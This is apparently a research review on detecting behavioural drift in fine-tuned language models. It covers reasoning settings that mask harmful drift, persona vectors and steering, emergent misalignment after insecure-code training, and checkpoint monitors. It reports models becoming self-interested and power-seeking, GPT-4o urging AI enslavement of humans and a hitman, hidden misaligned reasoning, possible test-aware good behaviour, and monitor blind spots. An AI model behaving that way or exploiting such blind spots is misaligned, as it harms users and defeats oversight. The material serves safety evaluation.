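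When Kaplan compared the reference version of Qwen with the unmodified model, with reasoning off, 30 stems gave a minimum detectable drift of 6.5 points. The standard error was therefore about 2.3 points. Because it shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, detecting a drift of *d* points takes

30 × (6.5 / *d*)² stems.

Halving the 6.5 points takes 120 stems, or 720 wordings. Detecting a drift of 1 point would take nearly 1,270 stems.

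Small changes in behaviour can matter to a company with many users. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's rate of flattery by 3 points. A test with 30 stems and a standard error of 2.3 points would detect the change only about one time in four. A test with 120 stems would detect it nearly three times in four.

A more consistent classifier would help much less than extra stems. When the classifier scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label to 98.5 per cent of them. It contributed between 2 and 16 per cent of the variability in the main comparisons, and the models' randomness contributed most of the rest. Collecting more replies to the same stems would average out that randomness but not the differences between stems. For example, fifty replies to Maya's plan reveal little about how a chatbot treats other plans.

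A judge can label replies consistently but wrongly, and its errors may differ between two versions of a model because fine-tuning can change how the model writes. Kaplan argues that the errors cancel out if they are the same on both versions, which is reasonable if the versions write in similar ways. However, some replies treated a question about the model as if it were about the user's own life, and the classifier put them in a category anyway. When Kaplan left such replies out, the drifts caused by harmful medical advice shrank by about 2 to 3 points, and three barely significant results lost significance.

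Researchers who find no significant drift should still report how large a drift their test could have missed. Kaplan takes the 90 per cent interval around the measured drift and uses the end farther from zero as a bound. One comparison gave a drift of −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. Another gave −4.7 with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2. Neither drift is significant, but only the first result rules out a drift of 5 points.

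Many published claims of drift would fail these checks. Studies of emergent misalignment in open models often report rates below 1 per cent. To distinguish a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The original evaluation had only eight questions, so Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a set of 822 prompts for the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

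### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5-9B has a setting that controls whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The version trained on 75 per cent harmful advice drifted by −30.4 points on self-interest with reasoning off, but by −1.2 points with it on, which is within the noise.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
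|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.5 | – | – |
| 5% | −0.6 | – | – |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | – | – |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 95% | −9.6 | – | – |
| 99% | −13.6 | – | – |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The figures are self-interest drifts in percentage points, and a dash means Kaplan reports no result. With reasoning on, Qwen's drift was significant only at doses of 90 per cent or more. With reasoning off, it grew with every increase in dose and was significant from 50 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, behaved much more like Qwen with reasoning off than with reasoning on.

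The models' medical advice followed the same pattern. Kaplan asked each version 240 medical questions that weren't in its training data. The 75 per cent version of Qwen gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of them with reasoning on and 42 per cent with reasoning off. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier detected only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful.

Here the configuration masks a tendency in the weights, much as foam packing masks the fragility of a glass. A company that tested the 75 per cent version with reasoning on would find nothing wrong. If it then switched reasoning off to save money, its users would get a far more self-interested model than the one it tested. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and reporting the setting with each result.

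An overall score can also hide drift in individual dispositions. In a preliminary run of seven dispositions with reasoning on, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most. Dispositions chosen that way tend to look more changeable than they are, so he wrote new stems for them, and the self-interest drift shrank to 12 points.

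The exact size of the hidden drift is uncertain. In two later experiments, Kaplan again measured the 75 per cent version with reasoning off and found drifts of −20.9 and −22.9 points, compared with −30.4 earlier. All three drifts are far larger than −1.2, so the difference between the two settings is much better established than any one of these figures.

### How reasoning might hide the drift

A little reasoning hides most of the drift. Kaplan let Qwen reason for a fixed number of tokens, cut it off if necessary, and had it answer. These are the self-interest drifts:

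| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

In the 75 per cent harmful condition, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning removed nearly four-fifths of the drift, even though the limit cut the reasoning short in 87 per cent of those runs. Longer reasoning reduced the drift only slightly more.

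Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence. At 75 per cent harmful, the drift was −22.9 points with nothing before the answer, about −15 with either filler, and −4.7 with the model's own reasoning. Filler therefore seems to remove about 45 per cent as much drift as real reasoning does. This result is shaky, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was significant in only one of four comparisons, and he chose these comparisons after seeing the data.

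The model might also have settled on a selfish choice in its reasoning and then written an acceptable answer. Kaplan cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which 40 to 80 per cent of a model's misaligned responses followed this pattern. He found little sign of it in Qwen. At 75 per cent harmful, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. At 100 per cent, the opposite was more common, with 22 of 335 replies giving a misaligned answer after aligned reasoning. The check is rough because he had validated the classifier only on answers.

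Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Mode mismatch:** The training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how the model answers directly more than how it answers after reasoning.
- **Restored training:** Reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to outweigh the newly learned tendency.
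- **Ceiling:** Reasoning raises every version's aligned rate, so differences between versions have less room to show.

The published rates allow a check on how much the ceiling explains. With reasoning off, the aligned rate was 87.8 per cent for the reference and 57.4 per cent for the 75 per cent harmful version, so the odds of an aligned reply fell by a factor of 5.3, from 7.2:1 to about 1.35:1. If the odds fell by the same factor with reasoning on, the aligned rate would drop from 96.6 to about 84 per cent. The test would easily have detected that 12-point drop, but the measured drop was 1.2 points. For the fully harmful version, the same calculation predicts a drop of about 20 points, whereas Kaplan measured 12.1. Harmful training needn't change the odds by the same factor in both settings, but the ceiling alone is a poor explanation of the result at 75 per cent.

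Mode mismatch explains why even dots might help, since any reasoning phase makes the situation less like the training examples. Other work has also found that misalignment from fine-tuning depends on how closely the situation resembles the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content. Models trained on the rewritten data gave misaligned answers about half as often on average. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that show broad misalignment only when a test includes cues from the training context.

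The model's own reasoning hid clearly more of the drift than filler did. Mode mismatch can't easily explain this difference, which favours the idea that reasoning restores earlier training. A direct test would be to fine-tune Qwen on the same harmful answers with reasoning included. If mode mismatch is the main cause, the drift should then also appear with reasoning on.

### Readings from inside the model

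Kaplan also measured how far each version's activations had moved along directions associated with seven traits, using published code from Nghiem and colleagues. He took these readings with reasoning off. For power-seeking, the trait closest to self-interest, they rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data. The table gives each measure for Qwen as a percentage of its shift at 100 per cent harmful:

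| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% |

The readings suggest that harmful training had changed Qwen well before it changed the answers Qwen gave with reasoning on. They don't predict what Qwen will do after reasoning, because Kaplan took them before it began reasoning. The two measures agree less closely for Llama. With 75 per cent harmful training data, its power-seeking reading had reached 94 per cent of its full shift, but its self-interest drift had reached only 61 per cent.

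The readings also respond to harmless changes. Qwen's power-seeking reading shifted even when all the training answers were correct, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful answers caused. The model's behaviour didn't become more self-interested, so a tester who compared a fine-tuned model with the original could raise a false alarm. Readings also vary between training runs. For some traits, two versions trained entirely on harmful answers, but with different random seeds, had readings that differed by about 20 per cent of the full shift. To attribute a shift to harmful data, a tester needs a matched version trained on harmless data, and preferably more than one training run.

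### Harmful advice in the training data and in the context

Training on harmful medical advice changed Qwen. To test whether similar material in the context would also have an effect, Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges before each question, written as if the unmodified model had given the answers. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score was 0.9 points higher after 100 harmful answers than after 100 correct ones, with a bound of 2.5 points. It gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions that it answered.

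However, after the harmful examples, the model used up its token limit before answering 55 of 790 test questions and 46 of 240 medical questions. This never happened after the correct examples. The bound covers only finished replies, so the test would have missed any difference in how the model would have answered the other questions.

Afonin and colleagues (2026) report that harmful examples in the context can have broad effects, producing emergent misalignment with no change to the weights. In a follow-up, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found several conditions that could explain why Kaplan saw no drift.

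They gave models eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice and then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when they presented the advice as examples of how an assistant responds than when they presented it as documents to consult. Grok 4.1 also showed this effect, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 (the family Kaplan's model belongs to) did not.

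How the examples are presented may also matter. When Liu and colleagues placed harmful advice in the assistant's earlier turns, much as Kaplan did, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers at most 4.8 per cent of the time. When they added an instruction to continue in the same style, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points. Kaplan's prompts, as he describes them, had no such instruction. He also used 100 examples. The effect of financial advice on Gemini was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often.

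Reasoning could also have hidden an effect of the context, as it hid the effect of training. Kaplan didn't run the examples with reasoning off, so his result doesn't show whether they would have changed Qwen's direct answers. Doing so would be the simplest way to narrow down the explanations.

The two experiments don't compare equal amounts of harmful advice, since the fully harmful version trained twice on each of 6,000 examples and the context held only 100. They differ more clearly in how long an effect would last, because deleting the examples from the context would end their effect.

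### Testing an ordinary update

Kaplan's study is a single-author preprint on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. He did only one training run for most doses, so the jump between 75 and 90 per cent harmful with reasoning on depends on a few runs, though those at 90, 95 and 99 per cent all show a clear drift. Drift may be easier or harder to detect in larger models. He also caused the drift deliberately, and real updates usually change many things at once.

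Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. This gives some reassurance about accidental drift, but not about a model that recognizes tests and deliberately behaves well in them.

The null test, resampling by stem, and bounds on null results don't depend on harmful training data, so a tester can use them on the flattering chatbot. But an outside tester can't train a matched reference version, so they can measure only the combined effect of everything the provider changed. The provider may also withdraw the old version when it releases the new one, so the tester should collect replies from the current version in advance, in two separate runs, with reasoning on and off if the provider allows it.

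After the update, the tester asks the new version the same questions as the old one, in the same settings. One judge should then score the old and new replies together. The judge is usually a language model as well, and if its provider updates it between the two tests, scoring each set of replies at the time of its test could make an unchanged chatbot look as if it had drifted.

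## Finding the direction of a trait in a model's activations

An outside tester sees only a chatbot's replies. A company can also record its own model's activations, and anyone can record those of an open-weight model. Kaplan's power-seeking readings came from activations, and testers can get a reading for flattery the same way.

At each layer, a model's activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait direction is a direction in this space that separates text showing a trait from text that doesn't. It is a persona vector if researchers found it by comparing a model told to show the trait with the same model told to suppress it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. (This is not the Chen who compared versions of ChatGPT.)

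### From prompts to a direction

Their recipe, as *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes it, uses five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions. For flattery, one pair might be "Praise whatever the user shows you" and "Point out faults, even unwelcome ones". The questions should leave room for either behaviour, as "What do you think of my business plan?" does. The tester then takes these steps:

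1. Run the model on every question under both kinds of prompt.
2. Discard replies that don't show the intended behaviour, usually with another model as judge.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each reply, then over all the flattering replies and all the honest ones.
4. Subtract the honest average from the flattering average.
5. Divide the result by its length, so that the direction has length 1.

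Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the tester asked three questions:

| Question about | Told to flatter | Told to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| A business plan | (6, 5) | (4, 1) |
| A poem | (8, 3) | (5, −2) |
| An essay | (7, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (7, 4) | (4, 0) |

Subtracting the averages gives (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both columns use the same questions, so the effect of topic alone cancels out, but any other consistent difference between the columns remains.

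The method varies between papers. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of ready-made sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and grammar, and takes the activations at the last token. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the system-prompt version of the method to 240 traits.

To score a new reply, the tester projects its average activations onto the direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For a reply at (6, 3), the projection is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.0. The flattering average projects to 7.4 and the honest average to 2.4, so this reply lies 72 per cent of the way from honest to flattering. A reply at (2, 6) also projects to 6.0, because differences at right angles to the direction don't change the projection.

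### Steering

A direction could separate flattering replies from honest ones without having any influence on what the model writes. To find out, testers add the direction to the activations while the model generates a reply, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

With *α* = 5, steering moves the honest average from (4, 0) to (7, 4). If the model then flatters users without being asked to, the direction affects behaviour. A very large *α* tends to make the text incoherent, so testers also have to check for coherence.

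Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used short stories the model had written about characters feeling 171 different emotions to find a direction for each emotion. Then they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions whose projections had best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most when used for steering (a correlation of .85).

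Successful steering is weaker evidence that a direction is the right one to measure along. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors have the same effect on the output, because some changes to the activations don't affect the result of the later layers, at least approximately and for small changes. Suppose the later layers of the two-number model respond only to the first number. Adding (3, 4) then has exactly the same effect as adding (3, 0), so the two directions steer equally well. But they give different measurements of how flattering a reply is. The replies at (6, 3) and (2, 6) both project to 6.0 on the original direction, but they project to 6 and 2 on the direction (1, 0), so only the second measurement makes the first reply more flattering.

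Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to find directions in two small models and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities ran from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either direction gave similar scores for the trait. These experiments are less convincing than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also give similar scores. Either way, a tester who uses projections as measurements should check them against the flattery that people find in the replies.

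### One direction, two readings

A tester can use the same direction to measure a state or a trait, depending on which activations they project onto it. Projecting activations from one answer measures a state, because the result describes the model in that context. To measure a trait, the tester averages projections over many neutral prompts, which ask for neither flattery nor criticism, and compares the averages of different model versions in the same configuration.

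Sofroniew and colleagues found that a single projection closely follows the context. When they changed only the number of milligrams in a message about taking a painkiller, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the model's projections onto the emotion directions changed with the dose. These directions represented whichever emotion mattered at that point in the text, and did not by themselves track any one character's feelings, including the assistant's.

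A projection can therefore reflect the user rather than the chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin measured Qwen 3 32B's projections onto a direction for its usual assistant character. Holding the model near that character while it wrote its replies barely changed the projections while it processed the user's messages. A tester measuring the chatbot's flattery should compute the projection on the chatbot's own words.

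The trait reading is based on the fact that the weights affect every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can amount to adding one constant vector to the activations at every token. If that vector points in the flattery direction, the fine-tuned model behaves as if someone were constantly steering it toward flattery, and the average projection of its activations onto that direction rises even on neutral prompts.

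In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) base a personality test on such averages. They measure how far the average for neutral prompts lies along the line between the two prompted extremes, then convert this into a score using a judge's ratings of the extremes. If the judge rates the honest replies 10 for flattery and the flattering ones 90, and the neutral average lies 20 per cent of the way from honest to flattering, the model's score is 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26.

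Ma and colleagues' scores changed little when they replaced the questions. Over ten sets of questions, the extraversion score of Qwen-2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored open-ended replies and 10.5 and 12.8 on two questionnaires. The average score also differed between methods. It was 43 with their method, 59 with the judge, and 48 and 67 on the questionnaires. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the extremes, which would make their scores inaccurate.

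Testers can mistake a reading of a model's state for a measure of its trait. Suppose a company projects replies to 400 neutral prompts onto its chatbot's flattery direction. The average is 3.4 for both the March and June versions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between replies. Maya then complains about a reply from the June version, which projects to 6.0. An engineer who treats 6.0 as the June version's trait will conclude that the update raised flattery by 2.6 and may roll the update back. But if she gave Maya's whole conversation to the March version, its reply might also project to about 6.0, which would mean the flattery came from the context and not the update.

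The same confusion can hide a real change. If the update had raised the average from 3.4 to 4.0, many replies from the June version would still project below 3.4, and an engineer who checked one of them would see nothing wrong. Averaging over 400 unrelated prompts for each version would clearly reveal the shift of 0.6, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.085.

The company should use one direction for both versions, since extracting a new one from each would change the scale along with the model. It should also take separate averages for groups of prompts that might matter, such as messages from distressed users, because an average over neutral prompts would miss a conditional trait.

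### How early the directions appear

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when trait directions form. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its weights from throughout pretraining, the first training on a large body of text. A model at this stage only continues text and doesn't reliably follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex as, say, malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

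The researchers looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 copies of the model's weights saved during pretraining. The earliest usable directions came after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed sooner, but earlier copies could not write coherent text that showed the traits. Humour developed much more slowly, and steering towards it had only a weak effect even at the end of pretraining. As a control, they also steered with random vectors of the same length and with vectors made after shuffling the labels on the replies. The real directions had three to ten times as much effect.

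The directions kept changing after they appeared, mostly early in pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, but early directions could still steer the finished assistant.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest published copy, saved 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, had usable directions. However, directions for evil taken from copies trained on fewer than about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

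Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these directions and that later training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses them. This is a good reason not to call a direction a trait. After 0.22 per cent of pretraining, before anyone had trained it to be an assistant, OLMo-3 could continue a story about either a malicious or a kind character called Alex. Finding a flattery direction similarly shows that a model can produce flattery. How often it does so depends on where its activations usually lie along that direction and on how the rest of the model responds.

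The pretraining results also matter when comparing versions of a model. A direction found in an old version may still steer a new one but measure the trait poorly, because steering can work even when the old direction is at a large angle to the new version's own. After extensive retraining, testers should check that the old direction still separates flattering replies from honest ones.

### An audit of 53 traits

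Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored how strongly replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100, with no steering and with increasing amounts of it. Zeng and colleagues sorted the traits into three groups:

- **Expressed by default:** The unsteered score was at least 70, and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points.
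- **Steerable:** The unsteered score was below 70, and steering added at least 10 points.
- **Resistant:** The unsteered score was below 70 and steering added little, or the recipe produced no usable direction.

Each cell gives the number of traits expressed by default, steerable and resistant, in that order:

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
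| General style and character (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| All (53) | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 6 |

Sycophancy was steerable in both models and was among the traits that steering increased most. Neither model was strongly sycophantic on these questions by default, but steering could make both so. For more than half of the traits tested in Qwen3-8B, the model likewise seldom showed the behaviour by default but had a direction that could produce it.

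Extracting a trait's direction can fail, for example, because safety training prevents the model from writing examples of the trait, which leaves the tester with no activations to average, or because the behaviour doesn't show up in single replies. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model would never behave that way.

The audit is least informative about the directions for traits that models already express, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, however good its direction is. Subtracting the direction and checking whether the behaviour weakens would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also ran no random-vector controls, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies as well as Qwen's. The three groups are a rough guide, since moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits in each model.

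### Trait or wording

Because the method keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of replies, a direction may capture the style of the prompts or replies. A model told to flatter will probably use more words like "brilliant" and more exclamation marks. The resulting direction could measure enthusiasm rather than flattery, in which case a chatbot that calmly approved a hopeless plan would get a low reading.

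*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives some support to this objection. It tests Sofroniew and colleagues' method with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. For example, a story about a desperate man may say that he has lost his job, his wife has left him and the police are coming, and words like these often occur near "desperate" in other texts. Word associations explain the painkiller test less well, since only a number changed, and they don't explain why steering works.

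Moskvoretskii and colleagues found direct evidence that the format of the prompts affects the direction extracted. They extracted a direction for evil from descriptions of a character, from dialogues and from stories. The cosine similarities between the three directions were all below 0.5, whereas changing the judge model while keeping the format gave similarities above 0.9. Steering with each direction significantly increased evil in all three formats, except that the dialogue direction had no clear effect on stories. The directions also produced different kinds of evil. For instance, sadism was rare when the researchers steered OLMo-3 with the dialogue direction.

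Three studies partly address the problem of confounds. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that persona vectors still steer well when different language models write the contrasting prompts, so the method doesn't depend on one author's wording. But many different vectors can pass a steering test, and these prompts all have the same format. *Persona Non Grata* matches the pairs for length and grammar, which removes some differences in style. Sofroniew and colleagues removed from their directions the main ways activations vary across emotionally neutral text, but they expect some confounds to remain.

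A tester can check a flattery direction with pairs of replies in which the warmer reply is also the more honest one. One reply to Maya might warmly praise her energy but say clearly that her plan has no prices and no likely customers. Another might approve the plan in two dry sentences. The dry approval is flattering in the sense that matters to the company, so it should have the higher projection. If the warm criticism projects higher in most such pairs, the tester has found a direction for warmth rather than flattery.

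## Tracking trait shifts while a model is fine-tuned

A company that fine-tunes its own chatbot can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If it measures each checkpoint along trait directions, it may catch a change in the chatbot's tendencies before any user sees it. The clearest reason to check is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task.

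### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and told someone who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight test questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

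The researchers also trained several control models. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests produced the effect. In the most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Hiding security holes from a trusting user is malicious, and the model may have learned that malice along with the code.

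*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues), an earlier account of the work, reports combined results from ten training runs on insecure code and six for each control, so one unlucky run can't explain the difference. The 20 per cent figure is less reliable because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

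Fine-tuning changed a trait of GPT-4o, in the sense used here, because the new tendency to misbehave was in the weights and appeared without any instruction to do so. The trait was partly conditional, since the fine-tuned model misbehaved more often when it had to answer in a code-like format.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each with its own direction. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,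 found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to being an assistant. If broad misbehaviour depends on a few directions, a tester might be able to detect it without reading hundreds of answers.

### Seven readings at every checkpoint

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this idea for four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they used contrasting system prompts to find directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

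Every ten training steps, they gave the model the same 115 neutral prompts, such as "My best friend betrayed my trust. How do I cope?" They recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, averaged them over the prompts, and projected the average onto each of the seven directions to get a reading for each. They then subtracted the readings taken before fine-tuning and called the result the drift vector. For example, if a model's harmlessness reading falls from 5.0 to 4.2 after 50 steps and its power-seeking reading rises from 1.0 to 1.5, those entries in the drift vector are −0.8 and +0.5.

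The readings take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The prompts and directions stay the same, so any change in the readings comes from the weights.

To link drift vectors to how often a model misbehaves, Nghiem and colleagues first had each checkpoint answer 72 questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out refusals, code and incoherent answers. They then trained a regressor, a program that predicts a number from other numbers, to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6 per cent, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate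 is above that threshold.

These labels are noisy. When all 72 answers count, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous if at least five are misaligned. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4 per cent would reach that threshold about one time in six. Some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may therefore be errors in the labels.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate regressor for each model on fine-tuning runs with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some harmful requests with compliant answers, and ordinary mathematics problems. They tested the regressors on runs with three other datasets, which contained number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. All the main runs used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

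### How many dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed

The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms. The table compares it with monitors that used other information:

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
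| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance along the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Engineers already record training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, but it is a poor guide to behaviour on other subjects. The "evil" vector, made with Runjin Chen and colleagues' method, detected nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a different regressor, it flagged only 8.4 per cent of the safe checkpoints but missed 14.7 per cent of the dangerous ones.

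A single number does worse than a seven-number profile because very different runs can share it. One axis, along which models became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variance in drift. Two Llama runs with different seven-number profiles moved almost the same distance along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2 per cent of the time.

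The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and warmth missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent. The monitor made the same number of errors with only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility as with all seven of its traits. Sycophancy was among the three least useful directions in every model where the ranking was informative. A company worried about flattery therefore can't assume that this monitor would detect it, and would have to calibrate a regressor on measured rates of flattery.

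The alarms rarely gave advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6 per cent. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Wang and colleagues report that their toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misalignment before sampled answers showed it, so earlier warning may be possible in some cases.

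A late alarm is less of a problem during training than after release, because nobody is using the model yet and the company still has the previous checkpoint. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so a company would probably have welcomed them.

None of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered an alarm. This is limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because all 12 used the number sequences, which barely changed the readings in most of the models. Even if the runs were independent, zero alarms in 12 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22 per cent of runs.

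### Harmless training also moves the readings

A harder test needs harmless training that changes the model a lot. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned every model on either 1,000 of the reckless answers or the 1,000 matching safe ones, repeating each kind of training three times. The prompts and the training method were identical, so only the content of the answers could explain a consistent difference between the reckless and safe versions.

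These are the rates of misaligned answers at the end of training, with the monitor's predictions:

| Model | Reckless: measured | Reckless: predicted | Safe: measured | Safe: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The safe answers moved Llama's readings 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen's 65 per cent as far. The full profile separated the two versions much better than the size of the shift alone, which would have made an engineer worry about both. Across the experiment, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones.

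The monitor is better at sorting checkpoints than at measuring how misaligned they are. Its predictions were too low for every model trained on reckless advice and too high for every model trained on safe advice. It also missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, all of them close to the 6 per cent line.

Measures based on a model's choices also change during harmless training, as Kaplan's readings did. Betley and colleagues tracked the probabilities that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave to misaligned options while it learned to write either secure or insecure code. At first the probabilities changed rapidly in both kinds of run, and the two separated only after about 40 steps. Before then, a comparison with the original model would have shown a large shift unrelated to the insecure code.

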